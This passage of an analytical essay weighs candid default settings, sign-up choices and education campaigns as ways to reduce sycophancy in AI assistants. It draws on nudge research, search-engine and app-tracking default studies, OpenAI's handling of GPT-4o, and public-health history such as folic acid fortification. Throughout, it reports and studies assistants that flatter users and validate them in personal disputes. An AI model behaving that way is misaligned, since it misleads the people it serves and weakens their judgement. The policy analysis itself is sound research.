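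| Replication Index | Nudges with positive results | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The row for structural nudges comes closest to a corrected estimate for defaults, but it is very uncertain. The plausible range runs from 0.00 to 0.43, and the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a positive one. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. This category also includes changes to the range of options and to their consequences, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of defaults.

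Szaszi and colleagues doubt that nudges have large and consistent effects, but they make an exception for defaults. They base this exception on an earlier meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, not on a new correction for bias. That meta-analysis's own check for bias was inconclusive.

Replication Index objects that the near-zero averages depend on both replies' assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Under that assumption, a mean near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges do the opposite of what their designers intended, yet 91 per cent of the estimates were positive. The replies explain this by inferring from their models that many negative results went unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little and a few may do a lot, which would produce a similar pattern with fewer unpublished negative results, and it isn't possible to tell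 from the data which explanation is right.

This criticism is fair, but a company or government can't use the alternative figure of 0.37 to predict the effect of its next nudge, because the figure leaves out the results that went the wrong way, and nobody knows in advance which those will be. A single average also hides how much the interventions differed. The largest effect in the collection, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions. Many customers finished their main course, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, and dividing by this small spread inflated the result. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

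Large trials run by government "nudge units" avoid much of the publication bias, because researchers had access to the full record. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, these 126 trials raised the targeted behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. But Choi and colleagues point out that this comparison left out defaults, so it can't show that the effects of defaults shrink in the same way.

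The case for defaults therefore rests more on records such as payrolls, where participation jumped when the default changed, than on the disputed averages. Choi and colleagues, who are sceptical about long-run savings, accept that automatic enrolment greatly increases the share of employees who contribute. A default can clearly have a large effect on an initial choice, but the average effect of 0.68 is a poor forecast for a new setting because it comes from varied studies and may be too high. The evidence for warnings is weaker, since the corrected average effect of nudges that provide information is zero, although Maier and colleagues found signs that some of those nudges work.

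### When defaults fail

Defaults have much less effect when they are far from what people want. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a pension plan with a much higher default contribution than usual. A year after joining, only 25 per cent of employees were still contributing at the default rate. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, about 65 per cent of new employees contributed at the default rate of 3 per cent. The plans differed in other ways, but the simple model predicts this kind of contrast, because more people gain enough from leaving a distant default to justify the effort.

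*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, concludes that a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether they know about the nudge. If that holds for defaults, a company could announce a new default without weakening it.

People can also undo some of a default's effect elsewhere. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that extra unsecured debt offset about 20 per cent of the pension savings created by automatic enrolment. Choukhmane found that automatically enrolled workers became less likely to save in their next employer's pension if they had to sign up for it, but carried on saving if that employer also enrolled them automatically. A good default in one setting may therefore leave people less prepared for a setting without one.

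The most serious failures occur when a firm profits from moving people off the default. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) calls a default "sticky" when more people keep it than would otherwise choose it, and "slippery" when it doesn't hold people as intended. Its main example is bank overdrafts. When a customer's account is empty, an American bank may cover a payment and charge a fee. A federal rule modelled on automatic pension enrolment prohibits these fees unless the customer has agreed to overdraft coverage, so customers who do nothing should be protected.

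But the banks earned fees from customers who agreed, and they controlled how they asked. Willis explains in *When Nudges Fail* (Credit Slips, 2013) that banks made keeping the default more burdensome than leaving it, which reverses the usual effect of effort. For instance, a bank that keeps asking until the customer says yes makes agreeing easier than refusing. Firms can also reverse the other channels by recommending the fee-paying option or describing a refusal as a loss of protection.

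When a firm persuades customers to opt out of a default, the result can be worse than if the default had no effect. In the simple model, the people who opt out are those with the most to gain from doing so. Willis argues that a firm may instead target the customers who will bring in the most revenue, and these may be the people the default would have helped most. The policy can then look protective while reducing political pressure for stronger rules.

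Willis expects a protective default to fail when a motivated firm opposes it and has access to the consumer, the decision is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. Pension enrolment did not face such opposition, because employers, pension providers and most employees all benefited from higher participation. A company that profits from an agreeable assistant would have much more reason to undermine a candid default required by law.

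Regulators could try to prevent this by making it harder to opt out, or by forbidding firms to treat customers who keep the default differently. Willis doubts that they could do enough, because firms are better than governments at reaching and persuading consumers, and American free-speech law limits how far regulators can control a firm's description of the choice. Rules strict enough to keep people in the default would also begin to take away the freedom that made it attractive. She concludes that a default is unlikely to protect consumers when firms have the motive and means to move them out of it, unless the law also regulates the product or practice directly.

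## How often people change settings, and what they pick when asked

Few people change the default settings of the software they use. Some like the defaults, while others don't know they can change them or never get round to it. Researchers can tell these groups apart by asking everyone to choose, or by changing the default and seeing who changes it back. Both methods have produced good evidence on search engines. There is less evidence on AI assistants, and most of it comes from company statements and short experiments.

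### Search engines

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recorded the searches of 1,461 American desktop users for about two months. Nearly all of them normally used Google. The researchers required one group to choose a default search engine and guided them through setting it up. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users picked Microsoft's Bing, so effort and forgetfulness can't be the main reasons the rest used Google. Among the Bing users, 14 per cent picked Google, although the whole sample contained only about 65 Bing users.

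The researchers offered a second group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and then left them alone. Of this group, 81 per cent accepted. Bing still handled 66 per cent of these people's searches after a week and 46 per cent after two months. When asked why, 42 per cent of the people who had stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort, and 38 per cent said they wanted to keep Bing.

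A third group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose a default. Of the Google users offered $10, 58 per cent switched, and a third of those picked Bing again once the payments had stopped. Only 1.2 per cent had picked Bing in the group given a similar choice without the two-week trial. Two thirds of those who stayed with Bing and answered a later survey said it was better than they had expected. Asking people to choose removes inertia, but their answers still depend on their beliefs about an option they may never have tried.

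By the end of the study, Bing's share of searches was about 40 per cent in the group with the two-day default and 22 per cent in the group that had to choose after two weeks. More people had accepted the two-day offer, which explains part of the difference. But Bing also kept a larger share of those who accepted it, 46 per cent compared with 35 per cent, probably because some of them would have returned to Google if they had been asked to choose.

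Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of the American market for desktop search. In the model, the effort of switching hardly matters, but about a third of users never pay attention to the setting. Asking new users of Google's Chrome browser to choose a search engine would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but users would be worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would not switch back. Some people who dislike a candid default in an AI assistant could likewise leave it unchanged. But the comparison is incomplete, because this kind of estimate values a product by what users would choose for themselves and leaves out any harm to their judgement or to other people.

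Evidence from Europe fits the prediction about choice screens, the menus that ask people to pick a search engine. The European Commission has required them on Android phones since 2020, and a study presented in the American case against Google found that they cut Google's share by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited this result and an earlier version of the work by Allcott and colleagues when it refused to make Google show choice screens (*United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, 2025). The court had previously found that many users don't know that they have a default search engine or that they can change it.

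Several states also asked the court to make Google pay for a national campaign to teach people about other search engines and how to switch. The court accepted that greater awareness could stimulate competition, but it refused because the states had not connected the campaign to Google's illegal contracts and had given no firm budget. The ruling therefore isn't evidence that a campaign would have failed.

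### Permission to track

When Apple users were asked about tracking, most rejected the old default. Until April 2021, an app on an Apple device could track users across other companies' apps unless they had turned tracking off in the settings. Apple then required every app that wanted to track users to show a prompt asking them to allow or refuse it. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) measured the result using data on billions of advertising slots. The share of American Apple traffic that advertisers could track fell from 73 to 18 per cent, while on Android devices, which the change did not affect, it stayed at about 94 per cent.

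Before the change, 21 per cent of users had opted out in the settings. Almost a year after it, 46 per cent had blocked all apps from asking. Of the rest, 64 per cent of those who saw a prompt refused. These figures are weighted toward people who see more advertisements, but the old opt-out rate still greatly understated how many people would refuse if asked.

Besides reversing the default, the prompt told people about something many had probably never considered and made refusing as easy as agreeing. Kraft and colleagues suggest that repeated prompts may also have annoyed some people into blocking all requests. The fall of 55 percentage points is therefore the effect of the whole change, and reversing the default alone might have had a smaller effect.

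More recent estimates of how many people accept differ. According to Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates*, 35 per cent of users who saw the prompt in the second quarter of 2025 agreed to tracking, up from 34 per cent two years earlier. Advanced Television's *Data* (2025) reports 50 per cent, citing AppsFlyer, another company that measures app marketing. The two companies' figures may cover different apps, which could explain much of the gap. In Adjust's data, acceptance ranged from 14 per cent for education apps to 50 per cent for sports games.

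Google and Apple users rarely changed a setting unprompted, but when asked directly, nearly all the Google users kept the one they had, while most Apple users chose to change it. If a company reported that only 2 per cent of its users had switched their assistant to a candid tone, that figure alone wouldn't show whether the rest preferred flattery or had never seen the menu.

### When ChatGPT began choosing for its users

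Before GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT users largely chose a model themselves from a menu. Some of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After the launch, ChatGPT began to switch to reasoning automatically when a question needed it. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and the share among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, from 7 to 24 per cent (quoted in Willison, 2025).

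Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, took the figures to show how few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o. This is probably right, but other things had changed besides automatic selection. The launch was heavily publicised, which attracts people who want to try new features, and OpenAI had also changed which models people could use and how many messages they could send them. A low daily figure also does not prove that people were neglecting the menu, since someone who needs careful reasoning once a week would not be counted on most days.

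The increase is large enough to matter even after a generous allowance for these factors. If automatic selection caused only half of it, daily use of reasoning models among free users would still have risen from under 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, without anyone having to learn what a reasoning model was. A company could handle sycophancy in the same way. Its assistant could recognise when someone was asking for a verdict on a quarrel and take more care to consider the other person's side. This would help people who never open a settings menu, though the assistant would sometimes misjudge whether they wanted a verdict or comfort.

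The ChatGPT settings that bear most directly on flattery are custom instructions, which can include a standing request for criticism, and preset personalities. OpenAI publishes statistics on what people use ChatGPT for and how use differs between countries and groups of users, but a search found no public figure for how many people have changed either setting. Any estimate of how many would keep a candid default therefore has to come from other products.

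### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o, a model it had updated to be more agreeable before reversing the update that April. Some users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

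The 0.1 per cent figure suggests that few people felt strongly enough to seek out the old model, but it is a poor measure of how many liked it. Most users didn't have the option. If one user in twenty had a plan that included GPT-4o, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it. Those users also had to pick it over a newer default, and some who missed its warmth may have settled for the new model's "Friendly" style. Some who did choose GPT-4o may have wanted it for brainstorming and cared little about its flattery.

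OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. People who never used the model menu therefore got an assistant partly shaped by the small group who had complained. A company that makes its assistant more candid should expect to hear mainly from users who dislike the change, because those who benefit from more honest answers may not notice the difference.

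### What people pick after trying different styles

Ibrahim and colleagues tested which style of assistant people choose when no assistant is the default. In the last of their five studies on how flattery affects relationships, they asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with each of three assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. The assistants appeared in random order as Models A, B and C, with nothing to indicate their styles. Participants then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to.

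People chose the flattering assistant 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random picking. The published test statistic implies that one of the other two was chosen about a quarter of the time and the other about a fifth. People who picked the flattering assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They also found it easier to talk to than people who picked the challenging assistant found theirs. Those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to cite its objectivity.

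Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough to address sycophancy. That is reasonable for personal advice, but the experiment measured a first impression after three exchanges with each assistant. The neutral assistant avoided any validation, as in the team's other studies. Participants weren't offered an assistant that was warm in tone but candid in substance, which might have drawn many of the people who simply wanted to feel understood.

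Conlon and Schwardmann found in an experiment on economic decisions that people don't always want more flattery. After each conversation, participants rated the assistant and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future conversation. To encourage truthful answers, the researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1 per cent of participants. The more sycophantic assistant scored 0.07 points lower than the ordinary one for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on a five-point scale. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, from an average of 65 per cent.

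These differences are tiny, and the last was significant only by a lenient standard. The underlying model mattered more, since people were 5.6 points more likely to want another conversation with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o. The safest conclusion is that extra flattery did not make the assistant more popular.

The two experiments are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann compared an assistant that already favoured the user's side with one that favoured it more, while the other team compared an assistant that flattered users with one that didn't. People may like some validation but get tired of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their assistants close to the level of flattery users like best. If so, users would not push companies towards more, but many might resist less. The subject probably also matters, since someone estimating a tax bill wants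 the right number, while someone describing a break-up may mainly want sympathy.

### Asking everyone at sign-up

Instead of setting a default, a company could make every new user choose a style. If people chose as they did in the three-way experiment, about 55 per cent would pick the flattering assistant. That would be an improvement if nearly everyone now has an agreeable assistant by default. A candid default that 80 per cent of people kept would be much more effective, since it would leave at most 20 per cent with a flattering assistant.

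The actual split could be quite different, because people using a sign-up menu would be choosing from descriptions of styles they hadn't tried. Some might pick "candid" because it sounds like the sensible choice, and then find it unpleasant. Others might avoid it because they expect rudeness. The company would also choose the wording, and "supportive" would probably attract more people than "tends to agree with you".

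The search experiment suggests asking people to choose only after they have tried the default for a while. In the model by Allcott and colleagues, giving everyone Bing at first and making them choose later would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points and leave users about as well off as before. The equivalent for an assistant would be to start everyone with a candid style and ask them to choose after a few weeks.

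Trying a candid assistant may do less to win people over than trying Bing did, though. People can see at once whether a search for a train timetable gave a useful result, but someone whose assistant advises them to apologise to their sister notices the lack of support immediately and may not learn for months whether the advice was good. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the flattering assistant found their conversations more helpful throughout than people with a neutral or challenging one did. Each person had only one style, so the trial can't show what they would have picked after trying another, but it gives no sign that people grew tired of flattery.

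A single choice also has to cover every subject, and many people would want an assistant to be warm about a bereavement but blunt about a business plan. The main advantage of asking people to choose is legitimacy, since those who pick the agreeable assistant after an honest description have at least decided for themselves.

### When a campaign does more than a default

The effects of a campaign and a default can be compared with simple arithmetic:

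campaign = reach × uptake × benefit,

default = share who keep it × benefit.

Reach is the share of all users who see the campaign, and uptake is the share of those viewers who then follow its advice. Benefit is the average gain for each person who follows the advice or keeps the default. In both cases, the calculation should exclude people who would have done the same anyway.

Suppose a campaign reaches half of all users and a tenth of those change how they use their assistant, while 80 per cent of users keep a candid default. If each of these people gains one unit of benefit, the campaign produces 0.05 units per user and the default produces 0.8. The campaign would do better only if it helped each person who follows it more than 16 times as much as the default helps each person who keeps it. The table shows this case and three in which the campaign does better, all with invented numbers.

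| Situation | Campaign | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit per person | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| Thorough lesson against a slight change in the assistant | 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Company persuades nearly everyone to leave the default | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 |
| Half of those who keep the default gain 1, half lose 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |

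The search experiment offers more realistic numbers. At the end, Bing's share was about 20 percentage points higher among people offered money to try it than among those who only had to choose a search engine. That is a high uptake for a campaign, and it took cash and step-by-step guidance. Among those who accepted the two-day default, Bing's share was 46 per cent after two months. If a campaign reached half of all users with an uptake of 20 per cent, and 46 per cent of users kept a new default, the campaign would need nearly five times the benefit per person to match the default. The lessons tested so far haven't shown anything close to that benefit, and the one specifically about sycophancy didn't improve people's final answers.

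The effect of Apple's prompt would be even harder to match with advice. The prompt made about three quarters of previously trackable American traffic untrackable. To match that, a campaign teaching people to use the old setting would have had to reach every trackable user and persuade three quarters of them to use it.

A campaign's lessons apply to every assistant a person uses, an advantage that the formula leaves out. A default affects only the customers of the company that adopts it. If that company has 30 per cent of all users and 80 per cent of them keep the default, the default covers 24 per cent of all users. A campaign could match this by reaching 80 per cent of users and persuading 30 per cent of those it reaches, which is ambitious but not absurd for something taught in schools.

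When a company retrains its assistant instead of adding a setting, the share of users who in effect keep the new behaviour is the share who go on using the product. That share could be very high if the change is modest. The small differences in demand that Conlon and Schwardmann found are mildly encouraging, though they came from adding flattery rather than removing it.

The overall share of users who keep a candid default can also mislead if the people who most need it are the most likely to switch it off. Suppose a tenth of users would each gain 5 units from the default and the rest would each gain 0.1. If 80 per cent of each group kept it, the average gain would be about 0.47 units per user. If 80 per cent of all users kept it but only a fifth of those with the most to gain did, the average would fall to about 0.18. To tell these cases apart, the company would need to know who had switched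 and what they were using the assistant for.

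## What public health learned about changing environments and changing people

For generations, public health officials have been choosing between changing products and advising people, and they can often count illnesses and deaths instead of relying on what people say they intend to do. In 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the best-known argument for changing conditions for everybody.

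### Many people at small risk

Rose distinguished the question of why one person falls ill and another doesn't from the question of why one population has more illness than another. Doctors tend to treat the two as one. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose, illustrates the difference with dirty water. Within a village, children whose families boil their water may be healthier, which suggests advising everyone to boil it. But villages with a clean water supply have less illness than those without, which suggests building a clean supply.

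A cause that affects everybody equally is hard to detect by comparing people within the population. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if all the popular assistants flatter people to about the same degree, comparing harmed and unharmed users will mostly show who is susceptible. Experiments that vary the assistant avoid this problem.

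Rose's central observation was that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. In his data, for example, the risk of Down's syndrome was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for those aged 40 to 44. But mothers under 30 had 78 per cent of all babies, and so had 51 per cent of the babies with the condition, compared with 13 per cent for mothers of 40 and over. Rose distinguished the high-risk strategy, which protects the people most at risk, from the population strategy, which lowers everyone's risk a little.

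Suppose people's readiness to think they are in the right is normally distributed, and anyone more than two standard deviations above the average damages their relationships. About 2.3 per cent of people are above that threshold. If assistants move everybody up by 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size of the effects in the three-week trial of flattering assistants, the threshold is only 1.8 standard deviations above the new average, and 3.6 per cent of people are above it. This small change in each person puts about 13,000 more people in every million above the threshold.

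This calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve even far from the average, that everyone moves by the same amount, that the spread stays the same and that harm begins at a fixed point. The result depends heavily on everyone moving by the same amount. If a random tenth of users moved by two standard deviations and the rest not at all, the average would still rise by 0.2, but about 7 per cent would be past the threshold. If that tenth were the lowest scorers, no additional users would reach the threshold.

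We can use the same curve to compare remedies. In the table, we start from the raised average and assume that a lesson lowers a person's score by 0.5 standard deviations, while a change to the assistant lowers everyone's score by 0.1.

| Remedy | Share past the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Lesson for a random tenth of users | 3.3% |
| Change to the assistant for everyone | 2.9% |
| Lesson for the tenth with the highest scores | 1.1% |

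The last row shows the high-risk strategy at its best, and it does much better than the weak change for everyone. But it depends on finding the right tenth, and Rose thought doctors were poor at this. In a British heart disease project, men who had both early signs of disease and other risk factors made up 2 per cent of the group. Only 22 per cent of these men had a heart attack within five years, and their attacks made up just 12 per cent of the total.

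*Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that the high-risk strategy can still be more efficient when most cases come from a group that doctors can identify. This could apply to chatbot-related delusions if clinicians learned to recognise the people in danger. It is less likely to apply to overconfidence in ordinary quarrels, where the three-week trial found no obvious vulnerable group.

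Rose called one drawback of the population strategy the prevention paradox. A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt every day never need it. People therefore have little reason to make an effort, and Rose was not surprised that health education had weak effects. Users who doubt every compliment from an assistant likewise give up something pleasant each time to avoid a mistake they usually wouldn't have made.

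### Protection with and without effort

In *A Framework for Public Health Action*, Frieden (2010) arranged public health measures in a five-tier pyramid. The base consists of reducing poverty and improving education. The second tier consists of changes that make the healthy option the default, such as clean water and safer roads. The third is protection that people need only once or occasionally, such as vaccination. The fourth is continuing medical care, and the top is advice and health education. Measures nearer the base generally reach more people and need less effort from each of them.

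Frieden's second tier covers measures that people would have to go to some trouble not to benefit from. Fluoride in tap water protects the teeth of anyone who drinks it. Where the water has no fluoride, health authorities can only urge people to brush, and people have to keep doing it. Even treatments that work well lose much of their effect when they depend on repeated effort. At least a third of patients don't take their medicines as advised. Clear personal advice doubles the success rate among smokers who want to quit, but about 90 per cent of them still fail.

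Retraining an assistant would belong in the second tier. A candid setting the user switches on once is more like a vaccination, and questioning every agreeable answer is more like keeping to a diet.

Some measures don't fit neatly into the pyramid. Frieden points out that a hard-hitting campaign against smoking is education, but it can also make smoking less socially acceptable, which changes the surroundings of people who never saw the advertisements. Garrott, Ogilvie and colleagues (2024), in *Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework*, tested the underlying idea by classifying the components of 26 diet and exercise programmes according to what each required of people. These demands seemed related to whether richer people benefited more, but not to whether a programme worked.

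That challenges Frieden, but the challenge is limited because Garrott and colleagues recorded only whether a result was statistically significant and its direction, so a tiny benefit counted the same as a large one. *The impact of the consumer and neighbourhood food environment on dietary intake*, a 2022 review, did find that measures such as changing prices at the till or the availability of foods tended to improve diets more than labels and other information.

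### Folic acid in flour and in tablets

Folic acid allows an unusually good comparison because some governments had it added to flour while others advised women to take it as a tablet. It prevents many neural tube defects, such as spina bifida, in which the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord fails to close properly. In a randomised trial published in 1991, a high dose taken before conception reduced the risk by 72 per cent. The United States required folic acid in enriched grain products from 1998, while European Union countries relied on advice.

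*Prevention of Neural Tube Defects in Europe* (Morris, Addor and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rate of spina bifida and anencephaly, a fatal defect of the brain, fell from 0.76 to 0.56 per 1,000 births in the United States after food was fortified with folic acid. In Canada, the rate of all neural tube defects fell from 1.58 to 0.86 per 1,000 after fortification. In Europe, it stayed at about 0.9. One meta-analysis found that only around 25 per cent of women took folic acid tablets at the right time.

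Morris and colleagues could also estimate what Europe had missed, because earlier research had established how risk varies with the amount of folate in a woman's blood:

new risk = old risk × (new folate level ÷ old folate level)^−0.81.

American-style fortification would have raised the typical European level from 14.1 to about 18.4 nanomoles per litre, which the formula translates into a 19 per cent lower risk. Applying this method country by country, they estimated that fortification would have prevented between 14,600 and 19,500 affected pregnancies from 1998 to 2017. There were 104 million births in that period, so it would have prevented one case for every 5,300 to 7,100 births. The flour would have made no difference for nearly every family, which illustrates Rose's paradox.

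*Reassessing Mandatory Folic Acid Fortification for Neural Tube Defect Prevention* (2026) disputes this evidence, citing earlier work by the same team that found no benefit from fortification at the population level and a strong link between falling rates and rising living standards. It also objects that people never consented to the extra vitamin and can't opt out. Comparisons before and after a law can make a general trend look like an effect of the law. But a randomised trial and a known relation between dose and risk both predict that fortification would lower rates, and rates did not fall in Europe, which had similar advice but no compulsory fortification.

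Advice can reach people and still fail if they act on it too late. *Falling Use of Preconception Folic Acid Supplements and Neural Tube Defect Prevention* (Schoenaker, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of women in England taking folic acid before pregnancy fell from 26 per cent in 2020/21 to below 20 per cent in 2024/25. Another 69 per cent started once they knew they were pregnant, so most women had evidently heard that folic acid was good for pregnancy. But the neural tube usually closes by the end of the fourth week, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. Advice to be skeptical of AI assistants can fail in the same way if a user starts to doubt an assistant only after sending an angry message it approved.

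### Taking something out

Salt and tobacco smoke are more like flattery than folic acid is, because the remedy is to remove something harmful. Most of the sodium in modern diets comes from packaged and restaurant food, so even careful eaters have limited control over how much they consume. Frieden reports that sodium intake fell by about 25 per cent over 30 years in Finland, where manufacturers reduced the salt in packaged food. The effect on disease is harder to isolate. Rose calculated from American data that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would correspond to about 30 per cent fewer deaths attributable to blood pressure.

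Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006. In the following year, hospital admissions for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, fell by 14 per cent among smokers and 21 per cent among people who had never smoked. Capewell and Graham (2010), in *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?*, note that the drop was uniform across social groups. People who had never smoked had no habit to change, and giving them leaflets would not have removed the smoke from the room. Admissions were already declining elsewhere in Britain, so the ban probably explains only part of the fall.

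### Who benefits from advice

A measure that improves average health can still widen the health gap between rich and poor. White, Adams and Heywood (2009) argue in *How and why do interventions that increase health overall widen inequalities within populations?* that inequality can enter at every stage of planning and delivery, particularly when a measure relies on people choosing to change their behaviour. Adams and colleagues say this is because better-off people tend to find health information easier to understand and have more money and time to act on it.

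Small differences at each step compound into a large difference in who benefits. In the earlier example of the folic acid leaflet, 80 per cent of women got through each of five steps, and about a third completed them all. If that were true of better-off women, but only 70 per cent of poorer women got through each step, 17 per cent of the poorer women would complete all five, about half the rate among better-off women.

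Fortification can narrow health gaps, whereas advice usually widens them. After Australia made fortification compulsory in 2009, neural tube defects fell by 14.4 per cent overall and by 74.2 per cent among babies of Indigenous women, according to *Folate Supplementation in Women with Pre-Existing Diabetes*. The Indigenous rate fell from 19.6 to 5.1 per 10,000, from well above the national rate to below it, though this figure is less precise because Indigenous women are a small group.

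Reviews of many measures broadly agree. McGill, Anwar and colleagues (2015), in *Are interventions to promote healthy eating equally effective for all?*, found 36 studies that compared effects across social groups. Every combination of taxes and subsidies reduced inequality, and all four dietary counselling programmes looked likely to increase it. Lorenc and colleagues (2012), in *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, identified media campaigns as particularly likely to widen inequalities. In the most recent overview, *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries*, Hayre, Canning and colleagues (2026) combined 35 reviews and concluded that measures needing little individual effort reduced inequality most consistently.

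The evidence most relevant to AI assistants is also the thinnest. McGill and colleagues found only one study of changes to food products themselves, the nearest equivalent to retraining an assistant, and it showed no difference between social groups. Many of the tax and subsidy results came from mathematical models. *The impact of public policy on socioeconomic equity in physical activity*, a 2026 review, also found exceptions to the pattern. Changes to urban design had inconsistent effects on inequality, while mass media had an equitable effect.

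A low-effort measure helps only the people who use the product it changes. Britain's compulsory fortification, which begins in December 2026, covers non-wholemeal wheat flour. Schoenaker and colleagues warn that this could widen inequalities because some ethnic minorities eat other staple foods instead. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving subscribers a more candid model and leaving free users with the flattering one.

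### Campaigns that worked

Advice has had some large successes, probably the greatest being the campaign to put babies to sleep on their backs. Several countries began telling parents to do this in the early 1990s, because babies who slept on their fronts were more likely to die suddenly and without explanation. In the National Infant Sleep Position Study, an American telephone survey, the share of babies placed on their fronts fell from 70 per cent in 1992 to 24 per cent in 1996. Sudden infant deaths fell by about 38 per cent over the same period, and few product changes have done as much so quickly. But advice can also do harm, as it did earlier when childcare manuals recommended putting babies on their fronts.

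Pictures on cigarette packets have had a smaller but well-tested effect. Brewer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to receive either pictorial or text-only warnings on their packets for four weeks. Forty per cent of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34 per cent of the text-only group. By the end, 5.7 per cent of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8 per cent of the text-only group. Most people in both groups carried on smoking, but an extra two in a hundred is a good result for a printed label.

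Each measure concerned one definite action, and people could tell whether they had done it. Parents could put their baby to sleep on its back every night without having to judge when the advice applied. The message also reached people when it mattered. Parents heard it from midwives and doctors around the time of a birth, and smokers saw it on the packet as they reached for a cigarette. The audience already wanted the result, since nearly all parents want their baby to live and many smokers want to stop.

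The warning labels tested on flattering chatbots also appeared at the right moment, but they didn't give people a specific action to take. Advice to ask the assistant a question instead of stating an opinion is much closer to "put the baby on its back" because it is specific. However, users would have no midwife to remind them and no visible danger to keep them motivated.

Tobacco warnings also came alongside other measures. Frieden credits much of the fall in smoking to higher taxes, smoke-free workplaces, limits on advertising and hard-hitting campaigns. He contrasts these with school programmes against smoking, which remain popular despite consistent evidence that they achieve little or nothing.

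### Does helping individuals delay reform?

Some behavioural scientists think that advice and nudges can do harm even when they work a little, because they distract from larger changes. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish the "i-frame", which focuses on helping individuals do better within the present system, from the "s-frame", which focuses on the system's rules and incentives. Both had long worked in the i-frame, which they now call a mistake, and they describe the results as "disappointingly modest". More seriously, they argue that such work has led researchers and officials to see social problems as failures of individuals, which suits companies that oppose regulation. They give the example of the oil company BP, which encouraged people to calculate their personal carbon footprint.

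Experiments give the charge some support. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that people were less willing to back a carbon tax if they could also choose a nudge that made green electricity the default. The nudge seemed to offer a painless solution. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax look less costly.

English obesity policy also fits the account. *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?* classified 312 policies from 1992 to 2020 and found that 43 per cent relied heavily on people's own effort, while 19 per cent required very little. Nearly two thirds of these less demanding policies were voluntary for industry. But the counts can't show that policies relying on people's effort crowded out those requiring little. Governments may have preferred measures that provoke less opposition, as Frieden suggests they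 do, and might have done even less if advice had not been an option.

Several of the published replies disputed the history. One commentator, who had led behavioural work in government for over a decade, accused Chater and Loewenstein of misunderstandings and selective evidence, and said the aim had always been to bring knowledge of behaviour into traditional policy, not to replace it. Information can also make reform easier to introduce. Adams and colleagues note that public support for England's smoking ban grew after it took effect, and they call for more work to persuade people to support such measures.

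Researchers could settle part of this disagreement. A small measure will reduce the pressure for a larger one if people mistake it for a solution, but it may increase that pressure if they learn from it how serious the problem is. A warning label about an assistant's occasional flattery could have either effect, depending on whether users see it as protection or as an admission of a fault.

Chater and Loewenstein's criticism also applies to some defaults, so it only partly supports the case for better default settings. If users can switch off an assistant's candid mode, the outcome still depends on individual choice, and the default belongs to the i-frame along with lessons and labels. A rule about how companies may train their models would change the system.

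### How far the comparison with assistants holds

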